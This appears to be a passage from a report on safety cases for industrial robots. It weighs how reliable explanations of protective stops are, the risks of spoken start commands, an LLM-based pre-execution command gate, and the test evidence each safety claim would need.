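All four have to hold at once. Suppose that the explanation is right in 97% of stops, arrives in time in 95% of those, is clear to the worker in 90% of those, and leads to the right action in 80% of those. The overall success rate is:

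0.97 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.66

The explanation would then fail to protect the worker in about one stop in three. It could still be worthwhile as an extra precaution, but it is far too unreliable to replace a scanner.

If the safety case relies on an explanation, the software that produces it also starts to look like a safety function. A language model that writes its own answers would be very unlikely to meet the required level of reliability. A few recorded warnings that the safety controller triggers directly might meet it, although the equipment's reliability doesn't show whether anyone listens to them.

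Warnings are also easier to justify than permissions, because a false "Stay back" usually delays a worker by only a few seconds, while a false "You may step forward" can be fatal. But Guiochet lists frequent false alarms among the hazards of the walking aid, and workers who repeatedly hear "Stay back" for no reason may start to ignore it.

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) similarly concludes that explanation methods for medical software are useful in a safety case but cannot assure safety by themselves. For most robots, the no-credit approach is therefore the better starting point. An integrator could later claim credit for particular warnings that have proved effective.

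### When a worker says "Do it"

Neither safety case would justify letting a worker restart the robot or change its mode just by speaking. In the example by Xu and colleagues, the robot proposes a new mode and the worker answers "Do it". Before acting on that answer, the robot has to identify who spoke, work out what they meant and check whether anyone else is in danger.

Voice recognition might identify the speaker, but the robot would also need to know where the speaker is and what they are authorised to do. A supervisor with permission to restart the robot could be talking on a radio at the other end of the site, and a visitor standing beside the beam might have no idea what the new mode involves.

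The software may also detect a command that nobody gave. If people near the microphone said 5,000 phrases in a shift and the software mistook one in 10,000 for "Do it", it would detect a false command about every second shift. Even a correctly recognised "Do it" might be an instruction to a colleague.

*Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) points out that if a robot acts on a request immediately, a misunderstanding may go unnoticed until its consequences appear, which could be too late if the robot is handling a steel beam. The robot can reduce this risk by repeating the command before acting. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) proposes that industrial robots also calculate their confidence in each command and ask for clarification when that confidence is low.

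Robots also need a safe response to silence. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, and all six tended to act even without a valid instruction. The paper argues that a safety case must specify what a robot does in this situation, and that the robot should stand still.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a program that checks commands before a robot acts on them. A language model lists possible hazards and any important missing information. SafeGate then applies fixed rules to accept the command, reject it or ask the user for more information. In tests that included 230 commands, SafeGate accepted significantly fewer unsafe or faulty commands than other methods while still accepting most harmless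 ones.

SafeGate would be a sensible but insufficient filter for "Do it". Its rules accept a command unless they detect a reason to reject or question it, so "Do it" could be accepted if the language model does not identify the possibility that someone is behind the beam. If the model does identify it, SafeGate may ask the worker, who may not be able to see behind the beam either.

The best reason to require a separate control is that people may be out of view. Like a reset button, the control should be placed where the worker has to go to check the area, because a worker can say "Do it" without checking. Stefanakos and colleagues similarly require more than one action or source of confirmation before MammoBot makes a safety-critical movement.

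Speech is still a reasonable extra way to stop a robot, but it is a poor way to start one. The dangerous error with a "stop" command is missing it, and a second control can protect against that. A "start" command is dangerous when the robot detects one that nobody gave, and adding another microphone would give it more chances to make that error.

The strongest objection is that walking to a button after every stop wastes time, which may tempt workers to bypass the sensors. A portable control could reduce the walking, but only if the worker can see the whole danger zone from where they use it. Designers should also try to reduce unnecessary stops.

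A spoken request could still prepare a change of mode. The worker says, "Do it", and the robot replies, "Slow mode is ready. Check both sides, then press the green button." The safety controller changes the mode only after someone presses the button and every constraint holds. The request should expire after a few seconds, or someone who later presses the button for another reason might change the mode without knowing it.

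### The evidence each claim would need

Some evidence for these safety cases exists, but very little of it comes from workers beside a robot that has made a protective stop.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue software cannot interfere with the safety functions | Tests with faulty software, heavy data traffic and attempted attacks | Engineers have established methods for such tests, but each installation needs its own |
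| People stay protected if an explanation is wrong | A guideword analysis of every message, and stopping tests wherever a message might send people | Guiochet and Stefanakos and colleagues show that the analysis is practical; Rashid's proofs cover a simple monitor |
| Explanations are faithful | Thousands of staged stops, including stops with two causes | HEXAR gave the true cause and nothing false in 93% of answers about a home robot |
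| Explanations are timely | The longest delay from the sensor reading to the end of the sentence | Several prototypes report average delays, but few report the longest |
| Workers understand them | Tests of what workers do, with realistic noise and all the languages spoken on the site | In the shelf-filling experiment, fuller explanations helped people put objects in the right place |
| Workers do not over-trust them | Wrong explanations after a long run of correct ones | Maze experiments on screens show that explanations that are easy to check can reduce over-reliance |

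Faithfulness is the easiest of the last four claims to test, because a computer can stage stops with known causes day and night. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Love and colleagues' search found the planted cause in all 687 tests with random behaviour trees, which suggests an error rate below about 0.4% for stops of that kind. To show that fewer than one explanation in 1,000 is wrong, a developer would need about 3,000 tests without an error. The tests would also have to resemble the stops that happen on the site.

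Over-trust is much harder to test because it may take months to develop. After a foam-beam experiment, an integrator could monitor the real installation and record how often people enter the danger zone after each type of message. If entries increased after a particular message, the integrator could withdraw that message before anyone was hurt. This would only work if the robot remained safe without the message, which is another reason to start with the no-credit case.
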